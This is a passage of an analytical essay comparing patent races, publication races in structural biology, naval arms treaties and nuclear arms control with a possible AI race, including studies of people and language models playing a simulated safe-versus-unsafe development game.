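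But Haddock also recognises a loss specific to resources such as oil and fish, where haste reduces the total amount that can be taken. Patent races have no equivalent. Gray's experiments did not use up any part of the telephone or make it harder for Bell to invent one. If one of two research laboratories closes, the other is more likely to win, but the invention does not grow the way a fish stock can when a boat stops fishing.

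Outsiders can also gain from an invention, and the firms leave those gains out when they decide how much to spend. Doraszelski cites a 1977 study in which Edwin Mansfield and colleagues examined 17 industrial innovations and estimated a median rate of return of 56 per cent for society and 25 per cent for the innovators. When outsiders gain that much, a race that wastes the firms' money may still be worthwhile, because customers get the invention earlier. But some companies collect patents mainly to block competitors, which can prevent later improvements.

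Patent-race models usually leave out any harm the invention might do to outsiders. If it could harm them, its early arrival might be the worst effect of the race.

### Granting the claim early

One way to reduce the waste is to end the race before the competitors have spent much. In 1977 the legal scholar Edmund Kitch compared patents to mining claims. A prospector who registers a claim can explore it without rushing to dig before the neighbours do. As Bamzai explains in *The Wasteful Duplication Thesis in Natural Monopoly Regulation*, Kitch's patent holder receives exclusive rights to a "prospect" soon after discovering it. The holder can then coordinate the remaining research, and other firms have less reason to repeat it.

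Critics soon replied that firms would race for the prospect instead. If anyone may claim it, firms will spend money to get there first and own everything that follows. The legal scholar John Duffy later wrote that trying to preserve the surplus by granting patents ever earlier was "to chase a phantom". Bell and Gray, for example, filed on the same day even though Bell's patent came early in the telephone's development.

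Lueck proposes making the award when the claimants differ most, which can reduce total spending. Under the contest formula, two equally efficient firms competing for 90 million dollars at a power of 1 spend 45 million in all. If one of them must pay three times as much for the same effort, the total falls to about 34 million, and if it must pay ten times as much, to 15 million. With three firms, a weak one may not compete at all. In the earlier example, if effort cost the third firm twice as much as the others, it would stay out and total spending would fall from 60 million to 45 million. Bamzai takes Lueck's argument to favour early grants, on the ground that claimants differ most in the early stages of discovery. That is plausible for prospectors with unequal skills, but early grants would not help where several firms start out equal.

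Haddock suggests another remedy for assets that people can describe in advance, such as minerals under the seabed. A government can claim ownership and auction the asset when it becomes worth using. Buyers then pay the government for the surplus, so nobody profits from starting too soon. Nobody can auction an invention that no one has yet imagined, so the law has to offer the discoverer something, and Haddock favours a right that expires. A temporary patent is worth less than a permanent one, which gives firms less reason to rush, but a patent that expired immediately would give them no reason to search.

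Having an official choose the winner creates another contest, this time to influence the official. In a 1982 case about cable television in Indianapolis, Judge Richard Posner described a policy of picking the most efficient company at the outset and giving it a monopoly in return for a promise of reasonable service and rates. That could save the cost of laying two cable networks, but Bamzai points out that companies may then spend the savings on lobbying for the franchise. He concludes that exclusive rights are probably worth their costs for private property but probably not for many regulated industries. Anyone proposing to settle a technology race early would need to show that the claimants are unequal and that the official choosing among them is hard to sway by lobbying.

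### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biology provides unusually good evidence of how racing affects the quality of work. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gives objective measures of each structure's quality. Two teams often pursue the same structure, and researchers can use the archive to identify which team finished first.

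Scientific teams that are beaten to a result, or "scooped", lose only part of the reward. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scooped teams' papers receive 21 per cent fewer citations. These papers are also nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school. But most scooped teams still publish. In a 2023 draft, Hill and Stein estimated that being scooped reduces a team's chance of publishing by only 2.6 per cent, and concluded that these contests are not winner-take-all.

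Even so, the competition appears to damage the science. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model a scientist who must decide how long to keep improving a project before publishing. More time means better work but a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists in the model rush those most. Hill and Stein found this pattern in the archive, where structures with higher potential drew more competition, were completed faster and were of lower quality. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since the archive began in 1971.

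The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, which suggests that competition causes at least part of it. If the only cause were that promising proteins are harder to map, all scientists should do worse on them to the same degree. A race therefore doesn't have to be close to winner-take-all for people to cut corners. A modest penalty for coming second may be enough when competitors can save time by doing worse work.

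### People and language models in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward a step and a half and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

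Unsafe choices exposed the winner to a risk of losing everything earned in the game. This risk rose with the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The data supported neither of the researchers' predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

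The prize rule may help to explain why the risk level mattered so little. The game is close to winner-take-all, since a lead of half a step secures the whole prize. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe earns 9 points from the rounds and 50 from half the prize, or 59 in all. A player who makes one Unsafe move wins the whole prize unless there is a setback. Even in the 90 per cent group, the risk of a setback from one Unsafe move is only 10 per cent, so that player can expect about 99 points.

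In unplanned analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. In the fullest statistical model, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8 for a player who was level and had just played Safe. An Unsafe choice in the first round also tended to be followed by more Unsafe choices.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the model and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

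Trailing players who chose Unsafe behaved differently from the discouraged firms in Harris and Vickers's theory, which cut their spending. The experiment's rules gave these players good reason to choose Unsafe, because it paid more in every round and only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. Someone certain to lose therefore risked nothing by choosing it. A real company that is far behind might face a similar choice if a shortcut is cheap and it has little left to lose. However, the experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play the race caused.

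In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17 per cent of the time (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) and 83 per cent of the time (Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent of the time. People chose it 56 per cent of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54 per cent, but the two played differently. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns, human players used all of them, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none.

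The best predictor of a model's next move also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the opponent's last choice; for GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players; and for two of the Gemini models, the level of risk. In races with three to five players, Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of competitors grew.

It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a different and much smaller model, which correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race. Instructions that described a company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way.

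## Arms races and limits set as ratios

A patent race ends when one competitor gets the patent, but an arms race has no set end, because each state wants to be stronger than its rival and has to keep building for as long as the rival does. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments by two states or coalitions in peacetime, resulting from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". He listed thirteen, beginning with a naval race between France and England in 1840. He excluded the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s because the Americans were apparently not reacting to anyone else's fleet.

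Arms races also differ from fisheries in what the competitors want. A halibut skipper who lands ten tons has ten tons to sell, and a rival's catch matters mainly because it leaves fewer fish in the water. An admiral with ten battleships is strong against a navy with five and weak against a navy with twenty. If two equal navies both scrap half their ships, neither becomes weaker relative to the other, and both governments save money. A cap on arms therefore helps rivals by letting them stop buying weapons that only offset each other's, while a cap on fishing helps by letting the stock grow.

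States may race even when none of them wants to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, which he calls the security dilemma. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary Edward Grey argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that the British navy could seize their colonies and trade. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, or when the same weapons serve for both. It is milder when a state could survive being cheated, because it can then wait to see what its rival does before arming.

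### The Washington quotas

After the war, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large battleship programmes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) says the British Admiralty found that it could not afford to continue the race but could not safely stop if the others went on. In February 1922 these three powers, with France and Italy, signed a treaty in Washington that gave each of them a quota of capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers). The tonnages in the table come from the treaty's text, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, reprinted in the series Foreign Relations of the United States (1922).

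| Power | Quota of capital ships, tons | Ratio | Ships of the largest permitted size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 |

With a few exceptions, the treaty barred its signatories from beginning a new capital ship for ten years. The three largest powers had to scrap the ships outside their allowance, removing the guns and other fighting equipment within six months and finishing the scrapping within eighteen. Each power also had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a replacement, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors.

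The treaty limited the quality of ships as well as their number, allowing no capital ship above 35,000 tons and no gun with a calibre above 16 inches. Earlier, when Britain introduced the Dreadnought, a battleship armed with only big guns, it made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. In 1908 Britain had 63 of the older type to Germany's 26, but it had authorised only twelve Dreadnoughts to Germany's nine. Huntington compares a race in numbers to a marathon, and a race in new weapons to a series of hundred-yard dashes in which everyone returns to the starting line. A treaty that fixed only the number of battleships would have left the powers free to start another race in new weapons.

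Japan had reasons to accept three fifths of the American quota. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the same treaty would shrink the American fleet. The United States also agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. An American fleet attacking Japan would therefore have had to cross the ocean without protected bases, and a Japanese fleet of the permitted size could not expect to win far from home. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". Jervis regards the arrangement as perhaps the most ambitious attempt to help both sides defend themselves, although it left the Philippines exposed. If the two countries had shared a land border, a ratio of five to three might have left the weaker one in constant danger.

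A halibut skipper may sell quota to another, and the rest of the fleet has little reason to care who catches the fish. But the naval treaty forbade its members to sell or give a warship to any foreign navy. If Italy had sold three battleships to Japan, both governments might have been satisfied with the price, but the United States would have faced a stronger rival.

### One battleship too many

The contest formula from patent races gives a rough idea of what cheating could have achieved. Suppose a navy's chance of winning a war depends on the square of its number of battleships. The United States and Britain, with 15 each, would each have a 50 per cent chance against the other. A sixteenth ship would raise the cheater's chance to 53 per cent. If Japan built a tenth ship, its chance against the United States would rise from 26 to 31 per cent. Real naval wars depend on much else, but a government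 would have needed great confidence to start one because of such a small gain.

The other powers would also have had time to respond. The treaty allowed a navy to replace a ship after twenty years and to begin the replacement after seventeen, which implies about three years to build one. A battleship under construction is hard to hide for that long, and once rivals discovered it, they could start building too.

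This threat of a response deterred violations, as fines and inspectors do in a fishery. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, argues that the main sanction behind an arms agreement is the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does. His example was the pause in nuclear testing at the time, which had no signed agreement and gave neither side a right to inspect the other. Such a sanction works only if the other side responds soon enough to matter.

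Suspicion could still be expensive. In 1909 the British government authorised four extra Dreadnoughts because it feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced. The fear turned out to be groundless. Britain paid for four more ships as a result, but the mistake did not force it to attack Germany before it was too late.

### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty set no quota for cruisers, the smaller, faster ships that navies used to scout, escort fleets and protect or attack trade. It only limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies then built cruisers up to those limits, and by 1931 the world had about seventy.

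The U.S. Naval Institute article harshly criticizes these "treaty cruisers" as slower than many of the light cruisers they were supposed to hunt and too weak to survive against a line of battleships. Experience in the war gave European navies no reason to want them. The American navy felt it needed them partly because they were the most powerful ships allowed in their class and partly because others had them. The cruisers also created demand for larger destroyers and better-armed aircraft carriers, and the article blames the treaty for raising naval spending "all along the line". That may be too harsh, since the cruisers could have cost less than the battleships the treaty prevented, and the article gives no totals to compare.

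Fishers can respond in the same way when a regulator limits only their days at sea, by spending more on something else that increases their catch. Suppose a boat catches two tons a day and fishes for 100 days a year. If the regulator cuts the season to 50 days, the skipper can restore the annual catch of 200 tons by buying a boat that catches four tons a day.

A quota on the catch itself avoids this problem. Naval negotiators could not set an equivalent limit, because they could not measure a navy's strength directly. They could only limit contributors to it, such as tonnage and gun caliber, and countries could still compete by building types of ship that the limits didn't cover.

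The naval powers did not extend the quotas to cruisers until 1930, partly because they wanted cruisers for different purposes. Huntington observes that Britain measured its need for battleships against other navies but claimed an absolute need for cruisers because of the size of its empire. An American plan would have applied the battleship ratios to cruisers, with a limit of around 250,000 tons. Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on naval history, reports that the British wanted 70 cruisers to protect trade, which would have required at least twice that tonnage even if most were small. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, the Americans wanted fewer, heavily armed cruisers to accompany their battle fleet, and the Japanese wanted many heavily armed ones to make up for having fewer battleships.

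A ratio cannot satisfy a state that wants a fixed number of ships regardless of what its rivals build. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 avoided this problem by dividing cruisers into heavy and light types and limiting each separately, so the powers could build different mixes of the two. Huntington dates the end of the cruiser race between Britain and the United States to that treaty.

### How the quotas ended

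Any of the five powers could end the Washington treaty for all of them at the end of 1936 or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. It had kept within the battleship ratio for more than a decade, and Huntington argues that inequality alone did not destroy the arrangement. The groups that took control of Japan in the early 1930s would not accept an inferior position that earlier governments had tolerated. Japanese admirals had already objected strongly in 1930, when civilian leaders accepted a ratio of seven to ten in the lighter ships meant to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific.

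Britain, the United States and France signed a successor treaty in March 1936, but Japan did not. The naval race between Japan and the United States resumed and ended in war in 1941.

A halibut skipper who dislikes the quota cannot withdraw from it and keep fishing, but a state can leave a treaty, and no authority could have compelled Japan to remain. The treaty therefore lasted only while each major power preferred its quota to an open race. But because Japan gave two years' notice, the other powers knew the limits were about to end and had time to prepare before a Japanese building programme could overtake them.

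### A quota of zero

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the mines. No country would be allowed to make bombs, and the United States, the only country with any, would give them up once the controls were working. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

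The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with states first banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks, then settling the controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Huntington notes that the Soviet Union naturally described the American proposal as a device to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. He adds that states which are ahead often propose a halt, as Britain repeatedly did to Germany between 1905 and 1912. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

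Even with perfect goodwill over the sequence, a quota of zero would have been harder to protect than a quota of fifteen battleships, because a breach of a given size matters more when the permitted forces are small. In the naval example, a sixteenth ship raised the cheater's chance from 50 to 53 per cent. If each navy had been allowed only three ships, a fourth would have raised it to 64 per cent. If atomic bombs are banned and one government hides five while the others comply, it is the only government with any.

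The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American study that preceded Baruch's plan, addressed this danger by proposing that the international authority spread its plants and stocks of material among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs and could start making bombs at about the same time. This was also a kind of quota, but it was meant to keep any country from getting far ahead if the agreement collapsed.

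It is uncertain how much advantage a few hidden bombs would have given a country. The United States openly held the only atomic bombs for four years, and this did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. A small secret stock might have achieved even less. But a government considering disarmament had to ask what would happen if a more ruthless rival had the monopoly, and it could not learn that from the American record.

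### From a small breach to breakout

In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) uses a calculation to show why fewer missiles can mean less safety. He supposes that a country can deter an attack only if at least 100 of its missiles would survive to strike back. He also supposes that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles.

If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs to fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the first 400 attacking missiles destroy about half and the next 400 destroy about half of the rest, so the attacker needs more than 800. If it has 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. Schelling worked out these three cases. The table adds a fourth, calculated by the same method, and shows how many missiles the attacker would have to hide if both sides had agreed to the same limit.

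| Limit for each side | Missiles the attacker must fire | Missiles it must hide | Hidden missiles compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | a handful | almost none |
| 400 | over 800 | over 400 | more than 1 times |
| 800 | over 2,400 | over 1,600 | more than 2 times |
| 1,600 | over 6,400 | over 4,800 | more than 3 times |

Deep cuts can make a small breach decisive. At a limit of 800 missiles, a cheater would have to hide a force twice as large as its legal one to be able to disarm its rival, and would probably fail to hide it. At 200, a handful of extra missiles would be enough. At 150, the attacker would need to fire only about 100, so it could disarm its rival without cheating.

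The calculation leaves out ways of protecting missiles, such as putting them in submarines that the enemy cannot find. Jervis argues that when both sides can be sure of striking back, one side can offset the other's new weapons by protecting its own, for much less than the new weapons cost, so neither needs to respond quickly to every increase. A small arsenal that is very hard to destroy may be safer than a large one in known locations, but this kind of protection cannot help a side that has no missiles.

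Breakout is a sudden or secret breach that gains a decisive lead before others can respond. Whether it can succeed depends on how long the cheater needs to gain that lead and how long its rivals need to notice and catch up. Suppose a country needs twelve months to build enough weapons to defeat its rivals, who would take four months to discover the work and another six to match it. The rivals would catch up with two months to spare. If the country needed only six months, they would be four months too late, even though they would have discovered the breach before it was complete. Better inspection can shorten the time to discovery, but it prevents a breakout only if rivals still have enough time to respond.

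The naval quotas had a large margin of safety. One hidden battleship would have given a state little advantage, and a fleet large enough to change the balance would have taken years to build. An agreement that depends on retaliation in kind needs some such margin, because a state that has already lost cannot punish the winner by resuming the race.

### Gradual advantage and thresholds

A share of a limit on arms can thus be worth keeping if more strength brings advantage gradually, even though strength is relative and the rivals are not dividing a stock. Suppose the two navies still have 15 battleships each, but the exponent in the contest formula is 50 instead of 2. A sixteenth ship would then raise its owner's chance of winning from 50 to 96 per cent. The quotas and the breach are the same as before, but neither navy could safely tolerate doubt about whether the other had one extra ship.

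Jervis suggests that rivals who distrust each other can divide a large exchange into a series of small ones. Each side can then check whether the other has kept its word before taking the next step, and loses little if the other has cheated. This suits rivals scrapping battleships one by one. It helps less near a threshold, where a single small step may leave a country defenceless.

People can also disagree about whether a threshold exists. When the American government debated a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb around 1950, opponents thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead in that weapon. Supporters believed that if the Soviet Union got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The government went ahead with the programme. According to Huntington, the Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United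 States. He thought the Soviet test had proved the supporters right to build one, but the test did not show what would have happened if the Soviet Union had been ten months ahead.

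## Whether the AI prize would go to a single winner

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb believed that coming second would be a catastrophe, and some people now believe the same about AI. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the winner's lead its usual name, a "decisive strategic advantage". By his definition, an actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

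Commercial leadership is a much smaller prize. A company with 60 per cent of the market for AI models might make large profits, but it could not disarm an army, and its rivals would still share the other 40 per cent. The lead can also change hands. Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the world's best model within two or three years. Conversely, a developer with few customers could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it kept its best system for its own use.

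The belief that AI offers the larger prize spread widely in 2024. In June, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, credits Aschenbrenner's essays and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with doing the most to spread the idea. By the end of the year, a commission that advises the US Congress had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI.

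Unlike the space race, which had an obvious finish on the Moon, AI improves continuously and has no clear end point, as the Stimson Center commentary points out. Anyone who expects a single winner therefore has to explain why being ahead at some moment would decide the race. The usual explanation has four premises: a small lead grows because AI speeds up AI research, rivals cannot copy the leader's work or catch up, the leader turns its capability into power before anyone can respond, and the leader keeps control of the system it has built.

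Someone who finds each premise fairly likely should be much less sure of the whole argument. If each of the four premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 24 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the chance is 66 per cent.

### How a small lead could grow

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a simple growth model in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) to explain how a lead can compound. If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, the larger one stays the same multiple of the smaller one. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, that multiple rises. AI research might follow the second pattern, since better AI can help build better AI.

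Suppose a developer's research output doubles in twelve months, again in the next six, and again in the next three. A rival follows the same path three months later.

| Month | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's output as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 23 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 4 |

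The rival is always three months behind, but the leader goes from being slightly more productive to four times as productive. These figures come from Forethought's growth equation, which would make the leader's output infinite in month 24, so something would have to slow its growth before then. The leader has three months to use its advantage before the rival reaches the same level.

The best evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up comes from inside Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent months investigating how much the company's own models accelerate its work. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase, and METR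 saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read much of the evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Models still do badly at inventing new training techniques, a central part of AI research, according to a test by the research group Epoch AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group asked two models to invent a technique and compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, adjusted for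 the slowdown in training, apparently by reusing older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that probably knew the published method from their training data also failed to match it.

Epoch tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found the same for publicly available models and warned that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. But benchmarks may overstate the models' abilities, because most consist of narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies of more open-ended research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the two questions rejected both results.

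METR's finding and Epoch's can both be right, because AI can double the pace of research without being able to do all of it. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do nine tenths of the work. The growth in the table continues only if AI keeps taking over more of the work people still do, including choosing which ideas to pursue.

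The lead in time would grow only if the rivals did not speed up too. If the leader works at double speed for a year while a rival three months behind works at the old speed, the gap grows to fifteen months' work at the old speed. If both double their speed, the gap stays at three months' work. In October 2026, after a year in which Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, its Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top of Epoch's capabilities index with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini was closer to them than it had been since February. So far the acceleration does not seem to have separated the leading American developers, at least in the models they have released.

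### Copying and catching up

The clearest public evidence on how fast followers catch up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days these models took to match scores that the best closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of four months for China's open-weight models. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to an army than most other skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months in that field.

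It is easier for an AI developer to follow than to lead, partly because the leader reveals information when it sells its product. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance rose with computing time. Forethought thinks this announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Competitors can also pay to use a leading model and train their own models on its answers. The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score drops about thirteenfold a year, or by nearly half every three months.

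A leader could close some of these channels. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would dwindle once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and a foreign government could not place a human spy in a team of AIs. The commenter also expects that a developer further into the process would be much harder to hack. On this view, a lead of several years would certainly be enough to outgrow everyone else, and a lead of months might be.

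Secrecy does not prevent a rival from making the same discovery independently, as Bell and Gray showed. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic's own refutation, reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. Neither company could have kept the result to itself for long through secrecy. This is one case in one field, but it suggests that neither developer was far ahead of the other in mathematics that month.

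The model that found Anthropic's algorithm was not on sale. All the figures on catching up compare released models, so they may understate how far behind followers are. If a developer had used a stronger model internally for six months before releasing it, a follower 93 days behind the released version would be about nine months behind. Outsiders have little chance of checking this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks rivals would benefit from copying some of what it knows.

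### The natural-monopoly debate

Some antitrust scholars expect a few companies to dominate AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two could, as when a second railway would only duplicate the first. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure. Training a leading model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as a company gains customers. Customers also supply data that the company can use to improve its model, which attracts more customers. Narechania and Sitaraman want the government to act before a small lead becomes impossible to overcome. It could, for example, regulate prices or finance public competitors.

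Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small enough, relative to the size of the market, to leave room for several firms. They roughly estimate that a company can spend about $1 billion on a training run and perhaps $5 billion on answering users' questions, and earn more than $10 billion.

They also argue that anyone willing to be slightly behind can save most of the cost. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better model for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research that made the training so cheap. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who waits two years can train an equally able model for an eighth of the original cost.

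Goldstein and Salib think customers' data matters less than it did. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Progress depends on how well engineers design the problems, which doesn't require hundreds of millions of users. Goldstein and Salib would leave the industry alone for now, because the hope of some monopoly profit encourages firms to innovate.

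Falling prices support their side of the argument. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) read by its best model. By August it charged $1.25 for a better one. A year later, two Chinese open-weight models could do many of the coding tasks that had lifted Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Investors had begun to worry that AI models would become a commodity. However, Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, and a monopoly in either could determine who can train a model at all.

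A competitive market also does not rule out a decisive strategic advantage. Customers have little reason to pay more for the newest model when they can get last spring's best one for almost nothing, but a government that gets a new weapon six months after its enemy may be defeated before it catches up.

### Turning capability into power

Being better at research does not by itself let a country dominate others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The country's military capability would have to jump very quickly, because other states could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere with the project. The new capability would also have to stop a nuclear-armed state from credibly threatening to strike back.

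Some analysts think superintelligence could meet the second condition by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can judge the matter, and compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their warning is fair, but it applies equally to anyone confident that the advantage would be decisive.

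Forethought examines how a country could become dominant without using weapons. If growth keeps speeding up, a country with more than half of the world's output could stop trading with everyone else and eventually produce over 99 per cent of it. A smaller country could not do this, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought suggests that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent, with the ratio of American output to everyone else's going from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

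This route looks slow unless growth becomes very fast. If the rest of the world did not grow, a country with half of the world's output would have to double its economy almost seven times to reach 99 per cent. At one doubling a year, other countries would have nearly seven years to copy its technology, form a bloc or attack. Forethought thinks doublings might eventually take only weeks. Even so, it tentatively concludes that the leading country would succeed only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

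Commercial incentives would work against that effort. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI companies could earn the most by selling their systems' advice to, say, German manufacturers, who would then own the new robots. Each generation of machines could build the next one in the same places. A government could forbid such sales, but it would give up income now for a larger share later.

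Mateusz doubts that even enormous superiority would let a country impose its values on others. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, who have Stone Age technology, have driven off every attempt at contact. These cases are limited evidence because the stronger side held back. A modern army that did not care how many islanders it killed could take North Sentinel in a day. Still, the cases show that a country with a long technological lead may be unable to get what it wants by means it is willing to use, and many people who hope that a democracy will win the AI race assume that it would use its victory humanely.

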